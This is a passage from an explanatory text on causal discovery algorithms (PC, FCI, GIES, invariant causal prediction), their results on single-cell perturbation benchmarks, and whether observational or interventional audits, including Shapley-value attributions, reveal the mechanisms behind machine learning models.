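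PC's output is less informative for education, income and savings. Education and savings are independent given income, so PC removes the edge between them and records income as the separating variable. Income therefore can't be a collider, and PC leaves education — income — savings undirected. This output represents three Markov equivalent graphs, the two chains and the fork.

Deterministic programs can break the faithfulness assumption. In the original loan example, postcode and approval always have the same value. Income is independent of approval given postcode, as the graph implies, but it is also independent of postcode given approval. PC would therefore remove both of income's edges, even though income is strongly correlated with postcode and approval.

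### FCI and partial ancestral graphs

The fast causal inference algorithm (FCI) drops the assumption that there are no latent common causes. It still assumes faithfulness and, in its usual form, no cycles. FCI begins by removing edges as PC does. Latent variables can make it necessary to condition on variables that are not neighbours, so FCI runs a second round of tests with larger conditioning sets. It then marks both ends of each remaining edge with a circle, meaning "unknown". Orientation rules replace a circle with an arrowhead or a tail only if that mark is the same in every compatible graph.

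The output is a partial ancestral graph, or PAG. Caetano and colleagues explain its four main edge types:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X is a cause of Y, directly or through other variables |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and they have a latent common cause |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X, but X may cause Y, or they may have a latent common cause |
| X o–o Y | The data leave the relation open |

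A plain arrow in a PAG does not by itself exclude a latent common cause in addition to the causal effect.

On the guarantor data, FCI returns income o→ approval ←o guarantor. This is a weaker claim than PC's, because an unrecorded variable might explain the correlation between income and approval. If we add a fourth variable, loan take-up, that depends only on approval, income is correlated with take-up but independent of it given approval. From this FCI infers approval → take-up, with no latent common cause of the two. With such a cause, approval would be a collider between it and income, so income and take-up would be dependent given approval, which they are not.

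An analyst can estimate causal effects from a PAG. Caetano and colleagues point to two algorithms, IDP and CIDP, that identify effects from these graphs, as ID does from a fully known graph. Researchers have applied FCI to image classifiers as well as to real-world systems.

### How an experiment splits an equivalence class

Observations of education, income and savings left three possible graphs, and randomising income distinguishes all of them. If income then correlates only with savings, the graph is education → income → savings. If it correlates only with education, the graph is savings → income → education. If it correlates with both, the graph is education ← income → savings. Randomising education is less useful because it can't distinguish the last two graphs.

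In 2012, Alain Hauser and Peter Bühlmann defined two causal graphs as interventionally equivalent if no data from a given set of experiments could distinguish them. Equivalent graphs must have the same adjacencies and the same colliders between unconnected causes, and they must still have the same adjacencies after each experiment removes the arrows into its targets. The result assumes that each variable is untargeted in at least one dataset. An experiment therefore determines the direction of every edge between a variable it targets and one it doesn't. The directions of other edges may then follow, because the graph cannot contain cycles or new colliders.

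Greedy interventional equivalence search (GIES) takes observational and experimental data and a list of the variables each experiment targeted. It scores a candidate graph by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for each edge. Starting from an empty graph, it adds edges, then removes them, then reverses them, continuing each phase while the score improves. It returns an interventional equivalence class. GIES assumes linear equations with Gaussian noise, no cycles and no latent common causes, and its greedy search can stop before finding the best graph. It extends GES, which works the same way but uses only observational data.

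Since randomising a variable hides its causes, the score leaves out that variable's equation in experiments that target it and uses it in the others. Viñas Torné, Fàbregas Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *PACER*, write this kind of score for a graph M as

f(M) = Σ_r E_r [ Σ_{j not targeted in r} log P(x_j | pa_j) ]

where *r* runs over the experiments, including the observational dataset, and E_r is the average over the data from *r*.

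Many recent algorithms use gradient methods to maximise such a score and add a penalty that discourages cycles. PACER needs no penalty because it draws a random order of the variables and allows arrows only from earlier variables to later ones, which rules out cycles. The probability of an arrow from *i* to *j* is p_ij × e^θi / (e^θi + e^θj), where the fraction is the probability that *i* comes before *j*, and p_ij is the probability of an arrow given that order. PACER adjusts the θ and p values to make high-scoring graphs more likely. It can handle thousands of variables, but it assumes clean interventions and no latent confounders, and the graph it returns is one member of an equivalence class.

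### Learning from several environments

In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction for cases where conditions change but no one has recorded which variables the change affected. The method takes data from several environments, such as hospitals or years, and looks for the direct causes of one outcome Y. Its key assumption is that the equation that determines Y stays the same across environments, though anything else may change. In its basic form, the method also assumes that no latent variable affects both Y and its causes.

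For every subset of the other variables, the procedure tests whether the relationship between Y and that subset, including the size of the remaining noise, is the same in all environments. It then returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

Suppose Y := X + N₁ and Z := Y + N₂, where both noise terms have variance 1, and X has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in another.

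- With no predictors, Y has variance 2 in the first environment and 5 in the second, so the empty set fails.
- With Z alone, the best linear prediction of Y has a slope of 2/3 in the first environment and 5/6 in the second, so Z fails.
- With X alone, the slope is 1 and the remaining variance is 1 in both environments, so X passes.
- With X and Z together, the prediction is X/2 + Z/2 with a remaining variance of 1/2 in both, so this set passes too.

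X is the only variable in both sets that pass, and it is the true cause. With the error rate set to 5%, the probability that the method selects any false cause is at most 5%, but if the environments differ too little, it will select no variables.

### Unknown targets

Another approach to unrecorded interventions treats the change of conditions as a variable. The analyst merges the data from before and after the change and adds a variable F, which is 0 for data from before the change and 1 for data from after it. Nothing in the system can cause F. Any variable whose relationship to its own causes differs between the two values of F is a likely target of the intervention. Variables downstream of a target may also have different values, but their relationships to their own causes stay the same.

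Caetano and colleagues use this idea to find the origin of failures in computer services and power grids. They learn a PAG that includes F and then score each variable X by the average difference between P(X | do(F = 0), z) and P(X | do(F = 1), z), where *z* is the values of X's possible causes. If a probability is not identifiable, they use the larger of the changes in its lower and upper bounds. For example, if the bounds move from 0.2–0.5 to 0.3–0.9, the score is 0.4. This is weaker evidence than a score computed from probabilities, since the two ranges overlap and the true probability may not have changed. Caetano and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods, especially with little data.

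### Choosing the next experiment

Results on how many experiments it takes to identify a graph apply to the worst case. In practice, an investigator can use the data collected so far to choose an experiment that is likely to rule out many of the remaining graphs.

If the two chains and the fork are equally probable, randomising income always leaves one graph. Randomising education leaves one graph with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 1.67. Randomising income therefore yields log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of information, while randomising education yields 0.92 bits on average. A Bayesian version of the method starts with a probability for each graph, computes the expected information from each feasible experiment, performs the one with the highest value, updates the probabilities and repeats.

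The calculation requires a lot of computation because the number of graphs grows quickly with the number of variables, so practical versions use a sample of plausible graphs. They also depend on the true graph being among the candidates. If there is a latent confounder and every candidate excludes it, the investigator may choose experiments that efficiently distinguish between incorrect graphs.

### Recovering latent variables

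In an image, the recorded variables are pixels, but the causes of interest may be the position of an object or the direction of the light. In causal representation learning, researchers try to recover such latent variables, and the causal relations between them, from the recorded data.

Observations don't generally determine what the latent variables are. Suppose the data come from two independent latent variables, A and B, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The variables (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent and have the same distributions, so an analyst has no reason to prefer one pair to the other. Suppose an experiment then raises the variance of A to 4. Only A changes in the original pair, but in the other pair both variances rise to 2.5 and the variables become correlated. If the analyst knows that the experiment affected a single latent variable, the original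 pair is the better description.

Identification results built on this reasoning typically assume that the experiments perturb every latent variable. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) argues that experiments on cells rarely satisfy this condition, because researchers can perturb only a small subset of genes. Much of the variation is then the same in every experiment, and it can dominate what the model learns. The paper proposes the more modest aim of separating the factors that respond to perturbations from those that don't.

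### Results on real perturbation data

Biology provides the largest test of these methods. Researchers can use CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene at a time and measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from two such datasets. One covers interventions on 622 genes in the leukaemia cell line K562, and the other covers interventions on 383 genes in the retinal cell line RPE1. Each has more than 160,000 cells, about 11,000 of them unperturbed.

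Nobody knows the true graph, so the benchmark uses held-out experimental data in its place. The first measure is how far the distribution of gene B moves when an experiment suppresses gene A, averaged over every predicted arrow from A to B. A higher average is better. The second, the false omission rate, is how often suppressing A detectably changes B when no directed path connects the pair in the predicted graph. Because of the 5% threshold in the statistical test, even a perfect graph would have a rate of about 0.05.

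Chevalley and colleagues found that methods that used interventional data did no better than methods that didn't. GIES did not beat GES on either dataset. Two simple observational methods did well: GRNBoost, which predicts each gene's activity from the others, and Sortnregress, which orders genes by their variance. The design of the test partly explains these results. Most algorithms could not handle the full set of genes, so the researchers divided the genes into groups and merged the resulting graphs. Any gene outside a group could then be a latent confounder within it. Genes also regulate one another in feedback loops, which most of the algorithms exclude.

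The finding prompted a competition, which Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023) describe in *The CausalBench challenge*. One of the leading entries, BetterBoost, tests whether suppressing one gene shifts the distribution of another gene's expression. It ranks gene pairs mainly by the result and uses GRNBoost's predictions to break ties. *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with the competition entries included. Those entries, which all use interventional data, took the top places even when they received only a quarter of the perturbations. The original conclusion therefore holds for the older algorithms but not for interventional methods in general.

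Mean Difference, one of the two strongest new methods, scores an arrow from gene A to gene B by how much the average activity of B changes when an experiment suppresses A. This is close to what the benchmark's first measure rewards, so a high score on that measure is less independent evidence than agreement with databases of known biological interactions. Mean Difference also agreed relatively well with those databases, but BetterBoost did not. The 2022 version of the benchmark turns the databases into undirected networks, so agreement with them does not confirm the direction of an arrow. Neither Mean Difference nor the first measure can distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through other genes, a limitation that the challenge report acknowledges.

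Results from 2026 point the same way. Viñas Torné and colleagues ran several algorithms on CausalBench, with these results:

| Method | Interventional data | RPE1: average shift | RPE1: false omission rate | K562: average shift | K562: false omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GES | No | 0.145 | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.192 |
| GIES | Yes | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.184 |
| Sortnregress | No | 0.157 | 0.110 | 0.161 | 0.172 |
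| PACER | Yes | 0.167 | 0.134 | 0.150 | 0.188 |
| PACER, linear version with gene knowledge | Yes | 0.213 | 0.148 | 0.183 | 0.190 |

GIES and GES still perform about equally well, and Sortnregress has the lowest false omission rate on both datasets. The best version of PACER finds stronger effects, but it also uses outside information about which genes can regulate others. The comparison does not include the competition winners.

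On a smaller and older dataset of 11 signalling proteins, interventions gave a modest advantage. Predictions were scored against a network that biologists agree on, though Viñas Torné and colleagues caution that it is imperfect. GES found 6 correct connections among 38 predictions and GIES found 10 among 58, so GIES was hardly more precise. PACER got 9 of 25 predictions correct without the interventional data and 10 of 24 with it.

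Sprengel and Velten (2026) give the clearest account of why theory and practice diverge, in *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*. They first simulated networks of 10 genes with known true graphs and scored each method from 0 to 1, penalizing false arrows more than missed ones. DCDI, a neural network method that uses interventions, scored 0.90, Mean Difference 0.80 and GIES 0.76. GRNBoost2, which does not use the intervention labels, scored 0.53, partly because it often reversed the arrows. With clean data and few variables, interventions had the advantage that theory predicts.

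The advantage shrank as the simulations became more realistic. With 40 genes, a few of them highly connected, GIES fell to 0.30. After Sprengel and Velten added measurement noise, DCDI lost much of its accuracy and Mean Difference did best on the larger networks. On real data from melanoma cells, Mean Difference again tended to score highest, and several causal discovery algorithms were close to random guessing. The algorithms also disagreed with each other, and across all 221 perturbed genes, no two predicted graphs shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows.

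In the simulations, GRNBoost2 confuses cause with effect. Mean Difference avoids this error by using the experiments directly, but it adds arrows where the effect is only indirect. Algorithms such as GIES and DCDI are designed to avoid both errors, but cells don't satisfy their assumptions about noise, cycles and latent variables.

Since nobody can perturb every gene in every type of cell, some researchers fill the gaps with predictions from a machine learning model. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that adding predicted perturbations improved the false omission rate of leading competition methods. But Alwani and Wang tested predictions from four other models in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes* and concluded that the predictions exaggerate effects and make causal networks harder to recover. A predicted perturbation comes from a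 model trained on earlier data, so it can't independently check that model as a new experiment would.

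## Can an explanation built from observations miss the mechanism behind a model's output?

An explanation built from observations can miss the mechanism behind a model's output. Observation and intervention on the inputs give the same answer if the records include every input the model reads and every combination of input values, the output is a fixed function of the inputs, and the analyst adjusts for the other inputs when estimating the effect of one. If any of these conditions fails, an explanation can fit the records perfectly and still be wrong about the cause.

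### When observation is enough

Write the model as y = f(x, r), where *x* is the input of interest and *r* is the values of all the other inputs. In every record with those values the output is f(x, r), because nothing else affects it. If an auditor takes an application whose other inputs are *r* and sets the input of interest to *x*, the output is again f(x, r). Therefore P(y | x, r) = P(y | do(x), r). An input intervention leaves the other inputs as they are, so averaging over the population gives

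P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(y | x, r) P(r)

This is back-door adjustment, with all the other inputs as the adjustment variables.

In the loan example, adjusting for postcode gives an approval rate of 0.5 for both high and low incomes, the same result as overwriting the income field. An auditor with complete records could therefore have reached the experimental result without rerunning any applications. The calculation depends on 100 of the 1,000 applicants: the 50 in postcode 1 with a low income and the 50 in postcode 0 with a high one. Without them, every high-income applicant would be in postcode 1 and every low-income applicant in postcode 0, so the auditor could not separate the effect of income from that of postcode.

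*Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (Chen and Bhatia, 2024) proves that if every combination of features has a positive probability, a feature is a direct cause of a model's prediction exactly when the two are dependent given all the other features. The paper treats the model as a causal graph in which features can cause the prediction but not the reverse, and no latent variable causes both a feature and the prediction. It can do so because overwriting a prediction cannot change the inputs, and only the inputs can affect the prediction.

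This test requires a great deal of data, because with 100 other yes/no features the data must cover 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Chen and Bhatia therefore look for assumptions that allow tests with fewer features at a time. One such assumption, weak faithfulness, requires the prediction to depend on each of its direct causes no matter which other features the analyst conditions on. A model that approves an application when exactly one of two unrelated boxes is ticked violates this assumption if applicants tick each box half the time, because neither box on its own then correlates with approval.

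In simulations with 100 variables and 100,000 records, the algorithms that rely on weak faithfulness were 93% to 97% accurate when the prediction had seven direct causes, and 85% to 90% accurate when it had ten. When an algorithm returned too many causes, the researchers kept only the correct number. An analyst studying a real model would not know that number.

### The audit file without postcodes

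Now return to the auditor's file of incomes and decisions without postcodes, which shows approval rates of 90% for high incomes and 10% for low ones. At least two models fit this file:

- The postcode model approves exactly the applicants in postcode 1.
- The income model approves high incomes and rejects low ones, but reverses its decision for the 10% of applicants whose account has a flag. The flag is unrelated to income and is missing from the file.

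If the auditor set every income to "high", the postcode model would approve 50% of applicants and the income model 90%. The auditor cannot tell the models apart from the file, even if it held a million applications with the same two columns.

An analyst might instead train a small, readable model to imitate the original and then explain the imitation. Trained on this file, the imitation would learn the rule "approve if income is high", which matches the postcode model's decisions 90% of the time. Fiddler Labs' *Causality in Model Explanations and in the Real World*, a blog post from a company that sells explanation tools, warns against this shortcut, using a similar credit model that relies only on postcode. It recommends intervening on the inputs by changing the postcode but not the income, and the income but not the postcode. An auditor can do this only with access to the model, which a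 file of past decisions doesn't provide.

### Coarse records, missing combinations and hidden context

The records can also contain a field in too coarse a form. Suppose a model approves every applicant who earns more than $40,000 and ignores postcode, but the file gives incomes only as "under $50,000" or "over $50,000". In the lower band, 80% of applicants from postcode 1 earn more than $40,000, compared with 20% from postcode 0. An auditor who compares applicants within that band will find approval rates of 80% and 20% and may conclude that the model discriminates by postcode. Exact income is a latent variable here, even though the file has an income column.

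Combinations that never occur cause a different problem, because the records can then be complete and exact and still not identify the rule. If income always equalled postcode in the loan example, every applicant would have either both values at 1 or both at 0. The model approves the first group and rejects the second. Four rules fit these records, and they differ only in the two cases that nobody has seen:

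| Rule | Postcode 1, low income | Postcode 0, high income |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode alone decides | Approve | Reject |
| Income alone decides | Reject | Approve |
| Both must be 1 | Reject | Reject |
| Either is enough | Approve | Approve |

With language models, the missing input is often context. An operator can place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before each user's message, and a search tool may add retrieved documents. Suppose a chatbot has separate versions for lawyers and the public, and only the lawyers' system prompt asks for citations. Lawyers also tend to write longer questions. In a log that contains only questions and answers, longer questions receive citations more often, so an analyst may infer that length triggers them. All three levels of causal question can coincide for a language model, but that result does not help here because it requires the analyst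 to condition on the root of the system, and the log omits the system prompt, which is part of that root.

Replaying the questions through the model without its system prompt would not settle the matter either, because the lawyers were using a different system. The analyst has to change only the length of the question and keep the rest of the context fixed. An unannounced update to the model halfway through the log has the same effect as a missing input. Random sampling of the model's words is less of a problem. If the randomness is independent of the inputs, the derivation above still holds with probabilities in place of single outputs.

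### When the experiment is right about the model and wrong about the world

Latent variables can lead an investigator to wrong conclusions about the world, even if the investigator has every input to the model and can run it at will. Suppose poor health makes borrowers less likely to repay and also raises their medical spending. The lender records spending but not health. Insurance cover also raises spending but does not affect repayment.

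Among borrowers with the same high spending, those with good insurance are less likely to be ill, because the insurance accounts for some of the spending. An accurate model will therefore use insurance, and changing the insurance field will change its output. This correctly shows that insurance is a cause of the prediction, even though it is not a cause of repayment.

Medical spending is a recorded effect of a latent cause. Cheng and colleagues call such a variable a proxy and accept it as a reasonable substitute for the cause. They regard insurance as a false positive, which an analyst can detect here because insurance is independent of repayment when nothing else is held fixed. This test misses other false positives, although they found few of these in experiments on partly simulated data. If a direct cause of the outcome has neither a recorded cause nor a recorded effect, they advise against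 interpreting the input experiments causally.

### Learning a causal graph over human-readable features

The condition about coarse records is hardest to meet for image classifiers. A network reads thousands of pixels, but people want explanations in terms of features such as wing shape or fluid in the lungs. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) try to determine from observations alone which of these human-readable features affect a network's output.

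They train a network on the pixels and record its prediction for each image. They then run FCI, a causal discovery algorithm that allows for latent common causes, on these predictions together with labels that describe each image, such as "curved beak". The only background knowledge they impose is that the prediction does not cause any feature of the image. The resulting partial ancestral graph can have three kinds of edge between a feature and the prediction. As before, a plain arrow means that the feature is a cause of the prediction, a two-headed arrow means that a latent variable affects both and the feature is not a cause, and an arrow with a circle at the feature's end leaves both possibilities open.

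If no edge connects a feature to the prediction, the two are independent given some set of the other features. The feature may still affect the prediction through another feature. Sani and colleagues call a feature causally irrelevant only if no causal path leads from it to the prediction.

These conclusions rest on several assumptions. A simpler function of high-level features must approximate the network's prediction, although the analyst may have labels for only some of those features. The features and the prediction must satisfy faithfulness and form no causal cycles, and no feature may determine another. The guarantee applies only in the limit of infinite data. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026) also uses FCI, on the grounds that analysts can seldom guarantee that they have measured every common cause.

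#### The simulation

Sani and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 simulated black-and-white images containing various combinations of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles, plus random noise. A simulated subject either responds to each image or doesn't. The subject has a 38% chance of responding if the image has neither a vertical bar nor a circle, 88% if it has only a vertical bar, 78% if it has only a circle and 98% if it has both. Rectangles have no effect on the response, but they are more common in images with a circle or a horizontal bar. Horizontal and vertical bars tend not to appear together.

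A network trained to predict the response from the pixels reached 81% accuracy on 2,000 new images. The researchers then left circles out of the list of features to imitate an analyst overlooking an important cause. With circles left out, rectangles correlated with the prediction for no apparent reason.

FCI marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the prediction and drew a two-headed arrow between rectangles and the prediction. It inferred that arrow from the horizontal bars, which are independent of the prediction given vertical bars but become dependent on it when the analyst also conditions on rectangles. Rectangles must therefore be a collider between horizontal bars and the prediction, which means that rectangles do not cause the prediction. So an analyst can sometimes detect an unrecorded confounder from the data and identify which feature's association with the prediction it confounds.

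The known causes in the simulation are causes of the subject's response, but the graph is supposed to explain the network. Sani and colleagues reason that an accurate network probably tracks the same causes. They could have checked this by adding rectangles to images and running the network again. They acknowledge that simulated interventions may be more informative when possible.

#### Birds and chest X-rays

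For the first real test, Sani and colleagues used a public collection of bird photographs with 312 yes/no attributes per image. They grouped the species into nine classes, balanced the classes and kept 3,538 images. Their network classified 86.6% of the test images correctly. They merged the attributes into 26 broader ones because many combinations of the originals would rarely or never occur. They then ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data and counted how often it identified each attribute as a cause or possible cause. It identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape most consistently.

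The second network distinguished 120 chest X-rays showing pneumonia from 119 with no findings, with 74.6% accuracy. The features were seven findings extracted from the radiologists' reports. Across 100 resampled datasets, the findings that consistently appeared as possible causes of the prediction were atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion (excess fluid), all clinically relevant to pneumonia. Some runs produced a plain arrow from these findings to the prediction, while others did not rule out a latent common cause.

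The X-ray result is weaker than its medical plausibility suggests. The comparison images came from reports with no findings, so none of them should have any of the seven features. Each feature therefore correlates with pneumonia partly because of how the researchers chose the images. Partial ancestral graphs have edge types that can represent this kind of selection, but Sani and colleagues set them aside as irrelevant to their purposes.

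They also ran two widely used feature-importance methods on the same networks. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one image, and SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs. Both highlighted areas of the bird or large parts of the lung. Wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same pixels, so a highlighted wing doesn't show which one matters. This is a fair criticism of pixel-level explanations, but it concerns the choice of features and does not establish that the graph found the right causes. The researchers also judged the outputs by eye from selected examples.

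#### What the graph leaves out

Sani and colleagues describe their graph as an intentionally coarse approximation, since the model computes its prediction from the pixels. The relationship between the pixels and the prediction is not confounded, because the prediction is a fixed function of the pixels. Two images that received different predictions in the recorded data would also receive different predictions if someone deliberately fed them to the model. Confounding appears only when the analyst replaces the pixels with a partial list of features.

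The choice of features therefore matters a great deal. Most algorithms for learning causal graphs fail when features determine each other, or nearly do, so somebody has to select and merge the features beforehand. Sani and colleagues considered several ways to extract features automatically and found none that suited the task. If the data can't rule out latent common causes, the graph may contain mostly circles and support few conclusions. There was also no known correct answer to check the bird and X-ray graphs against.

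The method's practical advantage is that an auditor needs only the model's predictions, which may be all that a company will release. An auditor with access to the model can often run a simpler test. Sani and colleagues mention researchers who compared the same images with and without violet surgical markings and found that the markings influenced a skin cancer classifier. In another case, users found that Google's image-labelling service called a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular". This is evidence that the edit changed the label of that photograph, but the edit may have altered more than skin colour, and we can't tell from one photograph how general the effect is.

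### Underspecification

Four rules fit the same records in the loan table. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that ordinary training has the same problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Developers cannot use held-out accuracy to choose between these models, so which one they get depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training.

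A simple example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference. The rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Fits that match the early data equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

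D'Amour and colleagues found similar behavior in large neural networks when they trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

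Researchers trained 100 versions of a model that scores how similar two sentences are. The versions matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then intervened on the input by swapping "a man", "a woman" and the name of a profession in otherwise identical sentences. In some versions, the model's association of professions with women closely followed employment statistics (a correlation of 0.7), while in others the link was much weaker (0.3). An explanation that is true of one version could therefore be misleading about another with the same architecture and training data and a similar test score.

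These models are now old, but the argument does not depend on their size. D'Amour and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of positivity, meaning that the training data lack the combinations that would separate the intended rule from a shortcut. They distinguish this from cases where the shortcut is the best predictor in the training data, as a surgeon's ink may be when it reflects information missing from the image. In those cases every well-trained copy of the model should share the fault, whereas with underspecification it may appear in only some copies.

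### Certifying that the remaining explanations agree

If several explanations fit the observations, an investigator could look for interventions on which they disagree. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, turn this into a procedure with a guarantee. They assign each intervention a cost, according to how far it departs from the observed case, and choose a maximum cost R. The procedure then runs as follows:

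1. Collect every candidate model that fits the observations.
2. Find an intervention costing at most R on which two candidates predict different outputs.
3. Perform it on the real system and discard the candidates that predicted wrongly.
4. Repeat until no intervention within the limit separates any of the remaining candidates.

To find which of the four loan rules the model uses, the auditor picks an applicant with a high income in postcode 1 and changes the income to low. The model still approves, which eliminates "income alone" and "both must be 1". The auditor then restores the income and changes the postcode to 0. The model rejects, which eliminates "either is enough" and leaves only the postcode rule. Because each intervention gives a yes/no answer, no procedure can guarantee to identify the right rule among four with fewer than two interventions.

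If the true model was among the original candidates, every candidate that survives the procedure agrees with it on every intervention within the limit, including those that nobody performed. The true model never predicts wrongly, so it is never discarded. When the procedure stops, no two survivors disagree within the limit, so they all agree with the true model there.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that observation alone cannot provide such a certificate. If two candidates fit the same records, an analyst who only observes must give the same report whichever is true. If the candidates disagree on a fraction *d* of the interventions, then when one of the two is true, the report will be wrong on average on at least a fraction *d*/2 of the interventions.

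#### Results on coloured digits

The experiments used images of three handwritten digits. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, high digits are coloured close to red and low digits close to green, so a network can get every label right by using either the shapes or the colours.

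Ordinary networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out ones. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' outputs differed from those of the shape-based rule 26% of the time, as often as the colour-based rule's outputs did, because the networks had learned to use colour. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, which added the missing combinations to the data, this rate fell to 3%.

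Khanzadeh and colleagues then audited 18 networks on ten images each. They could recolour a digit or replace it with a digit of the other size, and they counted two outputs as agreeing if their probabilities differed by at most 0.05. For the 15 networks whose structure matched the candidate models, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image at a cost limit of 0.5, with a total cost of 4.0. When interventions were chosen at random until the same stopping test was met, the total cost was 33.9.

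The true model was among the candidates for 96% of the images from these 15 networks. The researchers checked every certificate for these images against every permitted intervention, and all of the certificates held. Of the certificates for the remaining 4% of images, 12% were wrong.

The other three of the 18 networks had a hidden bypass. Every candidate model assumed that an internal unit representing the pointer digit controlled which of the other digits the network used, but in these networks the bypass controlled this instead. The certificates were still correct for changes to the image. When the permitted interventions included overwriting the internal unit and the cost limit was 1, 97% of the runs ended with a false certificate. All the candidates made the same wrong prediction about the unit, so their predictions never led the procedure to test it. Twenty additional interventions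 chosen at random exposed 69% of these false certificates.

The networks were also unusually easy to audit, because the researchers built them with one internal unit per digit. The method needs a finite list of permitted interventions, and the computation it requires can grow exponentially in the worst case. It does not yet explain large networks whose candidate mechanisms nobody can list.

### Interventions also leave inputs untested

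A defender of observational methods can reply that experiments also test only some of the possible inputs. A loan form with 30 yes/no fields has more than a billion possible combinations, and no auditor will try them all. A model could follow one rule on every tested form and a different rule on some untested ones. To draw conclusions about the untested forms, the auditor has to assume something about the model, just as an observational analyst does.

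The reply is correct about certainty, but it leaves out the experimenter's ability to choose cases. Records from ordinary use contain only the combinations of inputs that ordinary use produces. An experimenter can test a combination for which two explanations predict different outputs, even if no applicant has ever had it. If the auditor can also read the program, as with the three-line loan model, the code may rule out exceptions that testing would never find.

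Random tests can also put an upper bound on how common the exceptions are. According to Khanzadeh and colleagues, if a contradiction affects a fraction ρ of the permitted interventions, the auditor needs about ln(1/β)/ρ random tests to find it with probability 1 − β. For a 95% chance of finding a contradiction that affects 1% of interventions, that is about 300 tests. If the model departs from its usual rule on only one form in a million, the auditor would need about three million.

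## How should a feature be removed when its contribution is measured?

An auditor who knows that income affects a loan model's output may still want to know how much it contributed to the decision on one applicant. This requires comparing the output with and without the applicant's income. Because the model can't run with the income field empty, the auditor has to fill it with other values, and the result depends on which values are used. Averaging the model's output over the incomes of applicants who resemble this one in the other fields gives an observational score. Averaging it over the incomes of all applicants gives an interventional score.

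The interventional score is the better guide to which inputs a model uses, but it can depend on how the model treats combinations of inputs that never occur.

### The Shapley value

Most of the debate concerns the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning the players are features. A value function v(S) gives the model's expected output when we know only the features in the set S. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

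φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the amount that i adds once we know the features in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that i adds if we reveal the features one at a time in random order.

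Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, recall Shapley's result that the Shapley value is the only division of credit with four properties. The credits add up to the total, which for a model is the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. Two features that always add the same amount get equal credit, and a feature that never adds anything gets none. If we add two value functions, their credits also add. The theorem holds for any value function, so it doesn't determine how to remove a feature.

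### Two value functions

Let x be the case we want to explain and X a random case from the population. The conditional value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The analyst averages the model's output over cases that share the known values. The marginal value function is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

where S̄ stands for the features outside S. Here the analyst keeps the known values, copies the remaining ones from randomly chosen cases, and averages the outputs.

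Take the loan model that approves exactly the applicants in postcode 1, in a population where income matches postcode 90% of the time. For an applicant in postcode 1 with a high income, the value functions are:

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features, each credit is the average of two differences. Under the conditional version, income receives (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2 and postcode receives (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. Under the marginal version, income receives 0 and postcode 0.5. If the applicant had a low income instead, the conditional credit for income would be −0.2, which would suggest that the low income counted against the applicant, although the model never uses the income field.

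Income gets conditional credit because half of the orderings reveal it first, when it is still evidence about the postcode. Once we know the postcode, income adds nothing. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes functional from statistical irrelevance. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it never changes the prediction function's output, and statistically irrelevant if it carries no information about the response. Income in the loan model is functionally but not statistically irrelevant.

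### The causal argument for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues derive the marginal version from an input intervention that sets the inputs in S to x_S. The other inputs keep their usual joint distribution, including their correlations with one another. The output Y is f applied to all the inputs, which gives

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

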